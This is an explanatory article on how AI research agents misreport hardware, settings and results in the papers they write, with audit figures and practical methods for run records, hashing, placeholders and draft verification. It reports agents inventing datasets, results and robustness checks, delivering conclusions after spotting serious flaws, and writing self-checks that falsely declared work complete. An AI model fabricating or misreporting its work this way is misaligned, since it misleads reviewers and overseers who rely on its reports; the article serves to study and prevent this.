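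A simpler version is already possible. Zhang and colleagues released all 117 papers, and the main experiments ran on machines with a single RTX A6000, so anyone could search the papers for a different GPU. But the agents had the hardware details when they planned the experiments, so the search would measure how often they misreport details they were given, rather than how often they guess missing ones. It might be worth searching papers by people too, since Zhang and colleagues themselves give the hardware for a later set of runs as one H100 in one section and eight H100s in another.

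### What a manuscript can't show

A reviewer who has only the manuscript can catch a false statement if it conflicts with something else in the text or with general knowledge. The V100 in the denoising paper conflicted with neither. More serious errors can also be invisible in the manuscript, as they were in The AI Scientist's best-known success. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Zhang and colleagues call it the first paper written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review at a workshop.

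The accepted paper's test set overlapped heavily with its training set, which even a careful reader of the manuscript could hardly have spotted. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance than main conferences, and one acceptance among three submissions is too little evidence to estimate how often reviewers miss such flaws. Still, the acceptance shows that a paper with a basic flaw in its data handling can get past several people who read it properly.

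Invented data is hard to catch when the reported results are plausible. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two research agents an artificial classification task and deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples. No sound method should score much above 80% or 70% on such a test. The second version of The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset in five of its 20 runs, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Three of the five runs reported 100% accuracy and one reported 97.48%. A reviewer who knew about the mislabelling would have questioned those scores. The fifth reported 80.30%, almost exactly what a run that used all the supplied data should produce.

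Human reviewers in the study by Chen and colleagues also noticed numbers that defied common sense. One objected that random sampling should have scored about 0.5 instead of the reported 0.65. The automated judge, which could read the code and logs, found more of the invented results. Invented hardware details are likely to pass a common-sense check, because models tend to guess common values, which are the least likely to surprise a reviewer.

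Reviewers also have little reason to look for invented details. They mainly want to know whether the results support the conclusions, and in most papers a different GPU name would change neither. For example, Zhang and colleagues instructed their AI reviewers to check whether a paper specifies its hardware and running time, so a paper with a false GPU name does better on this point than one with no GPU name. A separate list of integrity checks covers the result tables, logs, figures and code, but not the hardware or software versions.

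Automated reviewers miss the same kinds of errors. The AI Scientist's own reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts in the study by Beel and colleagues. Its reasons included the single small dataset and weak theory, but it missed the wrong numbers and the unfinished sections. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted, so a rejection doesn't show that it found invented details.

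Fei and colleagues describe a language model judge that gave full marks on every dimension to a write-up containing invented details. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had studied two historical texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, for signs that they favored environment or heredity as an explanation. Its write-up described a robustness check in which it had cataloged 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. That catalog did not exist. The code contained only 10 features for one explanation and 11 for the other, all with scores that the model itself had assigned. The write-up also claimed that both texts had been read in full, although the downloads had been cut short.

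That judge graded the final write-up and never compared it with the code. A conscientious human reviewer might have done no better, because reviewers hope to find checks with exact counts in a methods section.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Medical journals tested human reviewers long before AI agents wrote papers. Editors inserted errors into a manuscript, sent it to their usual reviewers and counted how many of the errors the reviews mentioned. These experiments show how well reviewers catch errors that are visible in the text.

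Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted. The 221 people who reviewed it mentioned an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking them to sign their reports made no clear difference to how many weaknesses they found.

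In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and received 203 reviews of it. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and the few who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two thirds of reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

Training didn't help reviewers find many more errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three altered papers, each with nine major errors. Some reviewers received training after the first paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

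These figures may understate what reviewers notice, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not list the rest. They also come from medicine, where papers and reviewing customs differ from those in machine learning. Still, reviewers reported only about a quarter to a third of the serious errors they could have found by reading. The rate is presumably much lower for a false GPU name, which reading alone can't expose.

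### What reviewers do with the working files

Zhang and colleagues had every paper reviewed in two ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, read only the manuscript and scored it on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code then each reviewed the paper with access to the code, logs and results.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Mean score, manuscript only | Mean score, with working files | Papers with a mismatch |
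|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored slightly higher than the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42, weighted by the acceptance rate). When reviewers also had the working files, its lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09, which fits the difference in their mismatch rates. A Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models scored 5.30 on the manuscript alone, but all three reviewers with access to the files gave it 0, the score they were instructed to reserve for fabricated or trivial work.

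But the reviews with and without the files came from different reviewers. Across all 117 papers, Codex gave a mean score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, although both could see the files. Kimi Code's mean score was higher than that of the Stanford reviewer, which did not have the files. The fall in scores could be due to the files, the strictness of particular reviewers or the instructions. To separate these, the same reviewer would have to score each paper with and without the files.

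The scores also follow the mismatches only loosely. Kimi Code's papers lost almost exactly as many points as Claude Code's, despite having more than twice the rate of mismatches. The compiler paper that reported 87 benchmark programs instead of 20 scored 5.60 without the files and 5.33 with them. At least one of the three reviewers must have given it 6 or more, although the instructions called for automatic rejection when numbers didn't match the results. That reviewer either missed the mismatch, which the human auditors found, or didn't apply the rule.

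Access to the files improved detection in other comparisons too. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect faults such as data leakage and selective reporting. It did little better than chance with the paper alone, but clearly better with the logs and code. Fei and colleagues compared a judge that saw only the transcript of a run with one that could open every file and run code. The transcript-only judge found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had identified, and the judge with file access found 80.7%. The judge with file access also worked from a detailed set of rules, so the files don't account for the whole improvement.

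The agents that write the papers have full access to their own files, but this often doesn't prevent errors. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent found a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work and then delivered the conclusion unchanged. Lee and colleagues describe a subtler failure by an agent running on Claude Fable 5. The agent wrote a program to confirm that it had completed all its experiments, but took the list of experiments from its launch script instead of its original plan. The program reported that all 41 were complete, but four planned experiments were missing from the script and had never run.

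### Do better agents solve the problem?

Many of these figures come from models that newer ones have already replaced. Invented details may be a fault of weak agents that will disappear as agents improve, and the results by agent from Lee and colleagues give this view considerable support. Each model in the table wrote 15 papers.

| Model | Passed the integrity check | Numbers contradict the evidence | Paper differs from code | Describes work never done |
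|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The strict pass mark doesn't explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the integrity questions, GPT-6-Astra passed on 13 papers and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 each, but the other six models still passed on none. Progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 5 satisfied 59.5% of the integrity questions, down from 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

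GPT-6-Astra graded its own papers, which may have biased the result. When Zhang and colleagues had their three agents review each other's papers, Codex scored its own a full point above Claude Code's, while Claude Code and Kimi Code both preferred Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation in scores to how strict each agent was overall, and Codex may have given more weight to accurate reporting, where its own papers were the best. An independent judge should still repeat the grading before anyone relies on the figure of 11 out of 15.

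Some kinds of error may also become rarer faster than others. Fei and colleagues found invented results in only 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims, including descriptions of methods that the code didn't implement, were about equally common in all eight systems. They concluded that such claims were unlikely to disappear with stronger models. GPT-6-Astra, which wasn't among the eight, had no mismatches between paper and code in 15 attempts, which suggests that this forecast was too pessimistic. The two audits' findings on Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent. It rarely invented results outright, but all 15 of the papers it wrote for Lee and colleagues differed from the accompanying code.

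An agent can also have a low error rate because it attempts and reports less, which leaves fewer chances for error. Codex had the fewest mismatches in ResearchArena, but it planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of Codex's papers too limited in scope to support much of a conclusion. GPT-5.6-Sol, a later model from the same company, failed the integrity check on 9 of 15 papers when scientists had set the agenda. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but readers should probably not expect a rate as low as 5% from Codex papers on demanding problems.

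The figures also don't show whether GPT-6-Astra would leave out the GPU or guess when nobody had told it about the hardware. Lee and colleagues specified the computing resources in each task, as Zhang and colleagues did for their agents, so GPT-6-Astra's good record comes from work in which it had been given that information.

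## Recording hardware, software and settings while experiments run

A program has to write the run record during the experiment, because some of the facts are hard or impossible to recover later.

*Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026), a study of AI models that predict the effects of silencing genes, is unusually open about gaps in its records. The plan listed an estimated version of 4.44 to 4.46 for the transformers software library, but the files written during the run recorded 4.49.0. Those files did not name the GPU, and no full list of installed packages survived. When the researchers revised the paper, their machine had two NVIDIA TITAN RTX cards, but they reported these only as the current hardware, not as evidence of what the earlier run had used. A less careful author, or a language model, would probably have stated that the run used two TITAN RTX GPUs.

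### Which program writes the record

The launcher, the script that starts each experiment, should write as much of the record as possible. In Jr. AI Scientist, for example, a separate script already runs every program for the coding assistant, so its developers could add queries for hardware, software and settings to that script.

1. Before the run, the launcher assigns a run ID and saves the code version, the command line and the identity of the software container.
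2. On the machine that runs the job, it queries the GPUs and the driver.
3. A short function inside the experiment's own process saves the package versions and the final settings, after the program has loaded its libraries and read its options but before training starts.
4. When the run ends, the launcher adds the finishing time, the exit status and the location of the results. It does this for crashed runs too.

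The third step is the weakest because the function runs in the same process as the agent's code, which could interfere with it. But the packages loaded and the settings used can only be read from inside that process.

If a query fails, the record should say so. An older copy of PyTorch's script for collecting this kind of information, published by Caffe2, a related library, prints "Could not collect" for a missing value. A model drafting the paper may guess at a blank field, but if it copies "Could not collect" into the draft, the gap is at least visible.

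### What to query for each field

The table assumes an NVIDIA GPU and PyTorch.

| Field | Source | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model, number and memory | `torch.cuda` in the running process, and `nvidia-smi` | Counting every GPU in the machine, or shortening the name |
| Driver version | `nvidia-smi` or `/proc/driver/nvidia/version` | Reporting it as the CUDA version |
| CUDA version PyTorch was built with | `torch.version.cuda` | Copying the number that `nvidia-smi` prints |
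| Latest CUDA version the driver supports | The top of the `nvidia-smi` output | Treating it as the version in use |
| Package versions | The packages loaded in the running process | Copying `requirements.txt` |
| Container | The image digest, supplied by the launcher | Recording a tag such as "latest" |
| Code | `git rev-parse HEAD`, `git diff HEAD` and any untracked files | Recording the commit alone |
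| Configuration | The final values in memory | Copying the configuration file |
| Seeds | The values passed to each library's seeding function | Recording a seed that the program never applied |
| Precision | Number formats of the weights and of the computation | Writing only "mixed precision" |
| Wall-clock time | A clock read at the start and end of the run | Including time in the queue, or losing the time before a restart |

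One command collects most of the hardware fields:

```
nvidia-smi --query-gpu=name,uuid,memory.total,driver_version,mig.mode.current --format=csv
```

Dell's *PowerEdge* support page lists similar queries and warns against putting spaces between the items. NVIDIA (2026) recommends its Python bindings for tools that have to last, because the output of `nvidia-smi` may change between driver releases.

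Authors should copy the GPU's full product name. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) reports an "NVIDIA RTX 4090 Laptop GPU" with 16.0 GiB of memory. Without the word "Laptop", readers would assume the desktop card, which has 24 GB. Editions of the same card can also differ in speed. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) tested two editions of the RTX PRO 6000 with the same memory and the same number of processing units. Their highest reported rates for matrix products were 484 trillion operations per second on the Max-Q edition and 797 trillion on the Server edition.

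The number of GPUs should come from the running process, since `nvidia-smi` may list cards that the job isn't allowed to use. The record should also include each card's UUID, a unique identifier, because GPU 0 may be a different card after a reboot. Reported memory can be several percent below the nominal figure when error correction is on, so the record should keep the number and unit exactly as the query returned them.

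**CUDA.** CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and one machine can have several versions. NVIDIA defines the number that `nvidia-smi` prints as the latest CUDA version the driver supports, which may not be installed. *nvidia-smi output*, a question Eduardo posted on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a machine with CUDA 8, 9 and 9.2 installed on which the command printed 10.0. The number can also differ between two containers that share a driver, if they hold different copies of a driver library. NVIDIA has renamed the field "CUDA UMD Version", for "user mode driver", which may reduce confusion.

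PyTorch normally comes with its own CUDA libraries, so the relevant CUDA version for most papers is the one PyTorch was built with. The gene study used a build for CUDA 12.1, while the machine's driver later showed 13.0. The version that `nvidia-smi` prints isn't a strict upper limit either. The forum post *How to determine the highest pytorch-cuda version that my VM supports* describes a PyTorch build for CUDA 11.8 that worked on a machine where `nvidia-smi` printed 11.6. According to xCAT's *Verify CUDA Installation*, `nvcc -V` shows the version of the installed toolkit, and that version matters if the experiment compiled its own GPU code. PyTorch's collection script has separate fields for the driver, the CUDA build version and the CUDA runtime version, and a run record should keep them separate too.

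**Packages and containers.** A requirements file lists the packages someone requested, which may differ from the ones the program used. The line `torch>=2.0` allows dozens of versions, and even an exact version number can be wrong if the program ran in a different Python environment. A container image packages a program with the software it needs. The image's digest, a hash of its contents, identifies it more reliably than a tag, which someone can later move to another image. A program inside a container usually can't read the digest, so the launcher has to supply it.

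**Code and configuration.** Agents often edit a script and run it without committing the change, so the recorded commit may not match the code that ran. The output of `git diff` also omits files that nobody has added to the repository. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends saving both the configuration file and any command-line values that override it. The record should also include the final values in memory, since defaults in the code may appear in neither place.

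**Seeds and precision.** Python, NumPy and PyTorch have separate random number generators, and a programmer may seed one and forget the others. Even correct seeds don't guarantee identical results. Alpay and Başaran repeated operations on identical inputs and found that ordinary matrix products matched to the last bit, while two operations that add numbers in a varying order gave slightly different results each time. Precision also needs more than the half-sentence it usually gets. On the same card, products in bfloat16 had about eight times the rounding error of products in float16, although both are 16-bit formats. PyTorch also has a mode called TF32 that shortens 32-bit numbers during multiplication to save time, so recording only "float32" may not fully describe the precision used.

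### Settings that follow from other settings

Some of the values that papers report appear in no configuration file, because they follow from several others. The most common is the effective batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each update of the model:

effective batch size = per-device batch size × number of devices × accumulation steps

With gradient accumulation, a program processes several small batches and adds up their gradients before it updates the model. If each of four GPUs handles 8 examples at a time and the program accumulates over 4 steps, the effective batch size is 8 × 4 × 4 = 128. A writer who finds only `batch_size: 8` in the configuration and reports a batch size of 8 misdescribes the training, even though the copied value is real.

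Three passes through a training set of 51,200 examples process 153,600 examples, which makes 1,200 updates at 128 examples per update. Someone who repeats the experiment on one GPU with a batch size of 8 and no accumulation will make 19,200 updates, probably with a learning rate chosen for much larger batches. The same arithmetic can be used to check the record. If the log lists 4,800 steps instead of 1,200, each step is probably one of the small batches before accumulation.

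"Devices" in the formula means GPUs that process different examples. If a model is so large that each copy occupies two GPUs, eight GPUs hold four copies, and the multiplier is 4. Some programs define `batch_size` as the total across all devices, so multiplying it by the number of devices would give too large a figure. The function that writes the record should therefore calculate the effective batch size from the values in memory and save those values with the result. If an agent moves the example run to a machine with two GPUs and changes nothing else, the effective batch size halves to 64, even though no setting called "batch size" has changed.

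### A complete record for one run

This constructed example uses the same numbers. Dots mark shortened identifiers.

```json
{
  "run_id": "dropout-ablation-03",
  "status": "completed",
  "started": "2026-11-18T21:04:11Z",
  "ended": "2026-11-18T22:31:47Z",
  "wall_clock_seconds": 5256,
  "host": "gpu-node-17",
  "gpu": {
    "model": "NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3",
    "count": 4,
    "memory_mib_each": 81559,
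    "uuids": ["GPU-1f0c...", "GPU-52ab...", "GPU-9e37...", "GPU-c4d8..."],
    "mig_mode": "Disabled"
  },
  "driver_version": "580.126.09",
  "cuda_supported_by_driver": "13.0",
  "cuda_used_to_build_torch": "12.8",
  "python": "3.12.11",
  "packages_imported": {
    "torch": "2.11.0+cu128", "numpy": "2.5.1", "pandas": "3.0.5"
  },
  "container_digest": "sha256:7be1...",
  "code": {"commit": "4c1e9ab...", "uncommitted_changes": "changes.diff"},
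  "command_line": "train.py --config base.yaml --learning_rate 0.0002",
  "settings": {
    "learning_rate": 0.0002, "optimizer": "AdamW", "epochs": 3,
    "per_device_batch_size": 8, "accumulation_steps": 4,
    "warmup_fraction": 0.03
  },
  "seeds": {"python": 17, "numpy": 17, "torch": 17},
  "precision": {"weights": "float32", "compute": "bfloat16", "tf32": false},
  "data": {"train_examples": 51200, "sha256": "a91d..."},
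  "derived": {
    "effective_batch_size": 128, "updates": 1200,
    "warmup_updates": 36, "gpu_hours": 5.84
  },
  "results": {"file": "metrics.json", "sha256": "e03d..."}
}
```

The two CUDA numbers differ, but both are correct. The learning rate was set on the command line, so a writer who opened only `base.yaml` might report a different value.

The run ID and the results entry tie the recorded hardware, software and settings to one set of results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims in 18 of the 135 papers from the *Into the Unknown* audit. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributions, and a minority had no source in the agent's files. Without run IDs, even accurate records would be easy to misattribute.

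### How a correct query can record the wrong thing

On a computing cluster, people usually log in to one machine and submit jobs that run on others. The login node may have no GPU, or a small one for testing. An agent that runs `nvidia-smi` there to fill in its methods section will get accurate information about the login node, not the machine that ran the experiment. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends capturing the machine type, GPU, library versions and container during training, which avoids this problem.

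A cluster may also send ten runs of the same experiment to several kinds of machine. A single record for the project would then be wrong for some runs, so each run needs its own, and a job that spans several machines needs an entry for each machine. Mixed hardware matters most for claims about speed. Alpay and Başaran found that even two cards of the same model differed in speed by about 2.6% on one kind of matrix product, although their numerical results were identical.

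A job that runs on part of a GPU can be recorded as if it had the whole card. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one card into parts that behave like separate GPUs. lasy's *nvidia-smi* notes show an 80 GB H100 that offers up to seven instances of 9.75 GiB each. A job on one of these has about an eighth of the card's memory, but a query about the whole card will still return "H100 80GB". The record should include the MIG mode, the partition name, and the memory the process could use.

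Software can also change between runs. An agent that hits an error often installs or upgrades a package, so its first and last experiments may have used different versions. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that saves the versions of the packages relevant to a trained model and later compares them with the current environment. In tests with controlled changes, it reported exact version differences in those packages and ignored six unrelated changes. A reported difference means that a sentence such as "all experiments used PyTorch 2.11" needs checking, although the model's predictions may not have changed.

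The last problem is that the agent may be able to edit the record. It might do so innocently, by tidying a folder or regenerating a file after a crash. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, the model fills in a structured report at the end of a run. As a precaution, the controlling program then overwrites the paper's ID in the report with the one it originally assigned. A launcher can do the same for the GPU name and every other field it knows. *RECLAIM* also saves a command log, the software environment and a separate log for each GPU step. But the agent's commands run with write access to the folder that holds these files, so in principle they could alter them. A safer launcher writes the record from another user account and gives the agent a read-only copy.

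### Scripts, trackers and provenance standards

A plain script is enough for most small projects. The manifest script in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses Python's standard library and a call to Git. A fuller version needs perhaps a hundred lines and adds a few seconds to a run. But somebody has to maintain the script, and comparing hundreds of separate files is tedious.

Version control can also preserve the history of an experiment. The agent described in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) commits its training script, list of input features and results after every attempt, including those that crashed or that it discarded. Anyone can check out an old version and run it again. The agent itself decides which attempts to label "accepted" or "discarded", though, so the labels don't show that its decisions were right.

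An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, stores settings, results and files from many runs in one searchable place. It requires a server or a hosted account, plus some logging calls in the code. Some trackers collect hardware details automatically, but they mostly rely on the program to send them the settings. If the agent makes a mistake when it writes the line that logs the learning rate, the tracker can record the wrong value.

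Provenance standards describe how files were produced, in a form that other laboratories' software can read. The W3C PROV standard uses three basic categories: entities (such as a results file), activities (such as a training run) and agents (the people or programs responsible). RO-Crate packages research files with descriptions of this kind. Neither collects the facts itself, for example by querying a GPU, so a laboratory still needs a script or tracker to do this and must then translate the facts into the standard's terms. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that such records show what a system ran, but don't clearly link each claim in a report to its evidence.

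Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose adding that link. Each claim in a paper would become a separate log entry with a pointer to its evidence, the exact place in that evidence, the value found there, and a checker's verdict. In their example, a draft claims a score of 87.4, the pointer leads to the results of run 7, and the checker finds 84.7 and marks the claim as failed. A hardware claim could work the same way, with "H100" pointing to the GPU field of the record above. By the end, every scientific claim must have evidence, a failed check or the explicit status "unsupported", so the "V100" claim could not have gone through without one of these.

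This design requires the most work from an agent's developers. Yin and colleagues want agents to log what each draft and table was derived from, along with evaluations, rejected attempts and any human intervention. To limit the overhead, they suggest giving most items only an ID and a hash, and keeping detailed links for selected claims. They haven't measured that overhead or tested whether reviewers work faster with such a log, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the checker exists only as a description. A laboratory could still adopt the central idea with little effort by keeping a table of the paper's claims with a run ID and field name beside each. That is roughly the information a model must be given to draft a methods section from the record.

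### What a hash can prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a different file with that string is practically impossible. If a colleague received the hash of a run record on Monday and the record still produces the same hash on Friday, nobody has changed the record.

Alpay and Başaran built a whole archive this way. They stored 240 observations from hardware tests and calculated a hash for each. Every summary figure contains the hashes of the observations behind it, and every number in the paper contains the hash of its summary figure, up to a single hash at the top. Changing one observation changes its hash and breaks every link above it. An auditor can recalculate everything in one pass, without a GPU or a network connection. Checking one of the paper's 70 claims takes only 7 hashes. The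 extra work is fixing an exact file format, keeping all the raw observations and publishing a program that checks them.

The protection works only if someone else holds the top hash. A producer who has shown it to nobody can change a GPU name and recalculate every hash. A small laboratory can get most of the benefit by emailing the hash of each record to a coauthor, or posting it publicly, when the run ends.

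A hash doesn't show whether a file was accurate when it was hashed. If a program writes "V100" into the record of a run on an H100, the false record still gets a valid hash. Alpay and Başaran recognize the general problem and add tests of the measurements themselves. To check a claimed matrix product C = AB, for instance, they multiply both sides by random vectors and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less computation than repeating the product. If C is wrong, the chance that it passes k such tests is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about 0.4% for eight tests, apart from a small allowance for rounding. The vectors have to be unpredictable, because a result with an error half its own size passed when the producer knew them in advance.

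These tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show which machine did it. After one card had left service, Alpay and Başaran rechecked its record on another device. All 20 rounding measurements and all 8 classifications of repeatability were within tolerance. They couldn't recover any of the 8 speed measurements, which depended on the original card. The properties that another machine can confirm are therefore of little use for showing which machine ran the experiment. Alpay and Başaran call a record whose device no longer exists "hollow as evidence" even when all its hashes match.

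Their own paper may misidentify a device. It calls the second device an H200 NVL, which NVIDIA lists with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. But the reported test filled 144 GiB (about 155 GB) and read memory at 7.0 TB/s, and the text describes two chips in one package, where the H200 has one. These details fit a newer NVIDIA product, such as the B200, much better. There may be another explanation, but if the name is wrong, the hashes would not reveal it.

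Stronger proof of a GPU's identity would require the device to sign a statement about itself with a secret key built into the hardware. Few papers need that much security. The most common reason for a false GPU name is that nobody checked, and an independent launcher already prevents this by recording the name on the right machine.

| Option | What it adds | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain script | One file of facts per run | Perhaps a hundred lines of code | No search across runs |
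| Experiment tracker | Search and comparison across runs | A server or account, and logging calls | Stores wrong values as readily as right ones |
| W3C PROV or RO-Crate | A shared format for the history of files | Translation into the standard | Collects nothing by itself |
| Design by Yin and colleagues | A link from each claim to its evidence | Changes throughout the agent, at an unmeasured cost | Untested |
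| Archive by Alpay and Başaran | Proof that records are unchanged | Fixed formats, a checking program and an outside copy of the top hash | A false value also gets a valid hash |

For a single paper, a plain script run by the launcher, with hashes sent to a coauthor, probably gives the most benefit for the effort. A tracker is worthwhile when there are too many runs to compare by hand, and RO-Crate is worthwhile when the files go into a public archive.

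### Releasing the records

A record helps outsiders only if the authors release it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that the developers of 24 research systems had released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Beel and colleagues propose that AI-generated studies come with full research logs. These would contain the prompts, every intermediate version of the code, the abandoned runs, and timestamped notes of the AI model and system configuration, along with a container that reproduces the software. Agents can save these records with much less effort than people, who would have to stop and take notes. The abandoned runs are especially useful to auditors, who can use them to check whether the published result was the only attempt or the best of many.

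The proposal also includes automated reports on why the agent chose or rejected each method. These reports need more caution than the rest of the log, because a language model has to write the reasons and can invent them as easily as it can invent a GPU's name. A program can read the GPU's actual name from the driver.

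## Writing the methods section from the record

A complete run record helps only if the model that writes the paper is given the record and follows it. The four main ways to keep the model to known facts are, from weakest to strongest, telling it not to invent anything, putting the record in its context, having a program fill in placeholders from the record, and checking the finished draft to reject unsupported statements.

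### Instructions and context

An instruction is the easiest option, but at best it makes the model leave out the GPU's name. Lu and colleagues told the first AI Scientist to use only real results and real citations, but it still reported the false V100. An explicit ban on invented experiments also failed in Jr. AI Scientist.

Putting the record in the model's context supplies the missing facts, but the context shouldn't contain many other values that would fit the same sentence. The second version of The AI Scientist illustrates this. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the system writes the paper in a single pass and that a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then reflects on the draft.

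The system protects the numbers in its figures better than those in its text. *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walkthrough of the code, explains that a program removes the metrics from the summaries given to the plotting model but leaves the paths to the result files. The plotting model has to write code that loads the numbers, so it has little opportunity to retype them. The walkthrough describes no similar protection for numbers in the text.

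In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) reran the submitted code for 12 of this system's papers to check the reported scores. In seven papers, the scores didn't match. In four of those seven, the writing model had taken the score from a different attempt than the final code. For example, one final program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation study. Meng and colleagues explain that the writing model receives summaries from all four experimental stages and picks the most favorable score, but this can't fully explain the errors, because one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% worse than the correct one. Meng and colleagues also had to rewrite many of the system's prompts to suit their tasks, so the error rate may differ in normal use.

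The writing model can report the wrong settings in the same way, since each attempt may have its own learning rate and batch size. It should therefore receive records only for the runs the paper reports, with each run's record next to its results.

### Placeholders and linked numbers

A placeholder is a marker in the draft that names a field of the record, such as `{{gpu.model}}`. The model writes the sentence around it but never types the value. When someone builds the PDF, a program looks up each field and inserts its value. If a field is missing, the program stops with an error and produces no PDF.

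Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe an early method related to this one. Their system, data-to-paper, takes a dataset, analyzes it with code written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and writes a paper about the results. Its optional linking feature works as follows.

1. A program gives every number in the analysis output a unique label.
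2. The writing model sees the labeled numbers and must attach the matching label to each number it writes in the results section.
3. If the model needs a derived value, such as an odds ratio calculated from a regression coefficient, it writes a formula with a short explanation, and a program does the arithmetic.
4. Another program checks that every number has a label and that the label matches. If not, the model has to correct the text.
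5. In the finished PDF, a reader can click from a number to the table it came from, then to the output file, and finally to the lines of code that produced it.

If a number is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", and the system then aborts the whole run. This is stricter than a methods section needs, because a person could often fill the gap or remove the sentence.

The links cover only the results section. They also don't guarantee that the text describes a number correctly, since a model can label the patients' average age correctly in the link but call it the controls' average age in the text. Ifargan and colleagues report that 80–90% of the papers on simple research goals had no major errors, but they produced those papers without the linking feature, so the figure doesn't show how much linking helps.

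People can use similar methods for their own papers. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) comes with a command that checks 779 recording files against their hashes, regenerates 13 output files, and compares each with the stored copy byte for byte. The released files include the paper's computed tables and a list of the numbers in its text, with the section where each appears. But the command doesn't check the text itself, so it would miss a number mistyped while being copied from the list into the paper. Placeholders would prevent such errors.

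### Checks after drafting

The model can still write "V100" directly instead of using a placeholder, so a program also has to check the finished draft.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with such a check. After the experiments, a program builds a registry of measured numbers, with the mean, standard deviation and individual seed results for each condition. It also makes complete results tables from the registry and inserts them into the drafting prompt. The writing model can read the registry but can't change it.

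After the model drafts and revises the paper, a verifier extracts every numerical claim and looks for it among the registered values for the same condition. If it can't match a number in the abstract, experiments or results section, it rejects the document. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder. The system also does not start a draft if the experiments produced no usable measurement. Of 70 runs with varying amounts of human guidance, 13 failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of these stopped at the drafting stage.

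Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without verification on ten topics and kept the best-scoring of three attempts at each. Five papers scored high enough for acceptance without verification, compared with three with it, but three of those five contained values that no run had measured. A manual audit found no such values with verification on. Ten topics are too few to say much about the acceptance rate, and choosing the best-scoring attempt may have favored drafts with invented results. The test also didn't separate the effect of the ready-made tables from that of the verifier.

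The registry Liu and colleagues describe doesn't include text values such as a GPU name. The system detects the hardware at the start to plan feasible experiments, but the paper mentions no step that adds the hardware to the registry or compares it with the draft. It also mentions no check on software versions or the optimizer's name. For settings, the system has standard prompt text about reporting hyperparameters, which is an instruction rather than a check.

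A paper can pass the number check and still misdescribe the method. Meng and colleagues found that the methods section matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers by AutoResearchClaw. They attribute this to the system's separate coding and writing stages, because the writing model is given no account of how the program works and makes up a description from information about the experiments.

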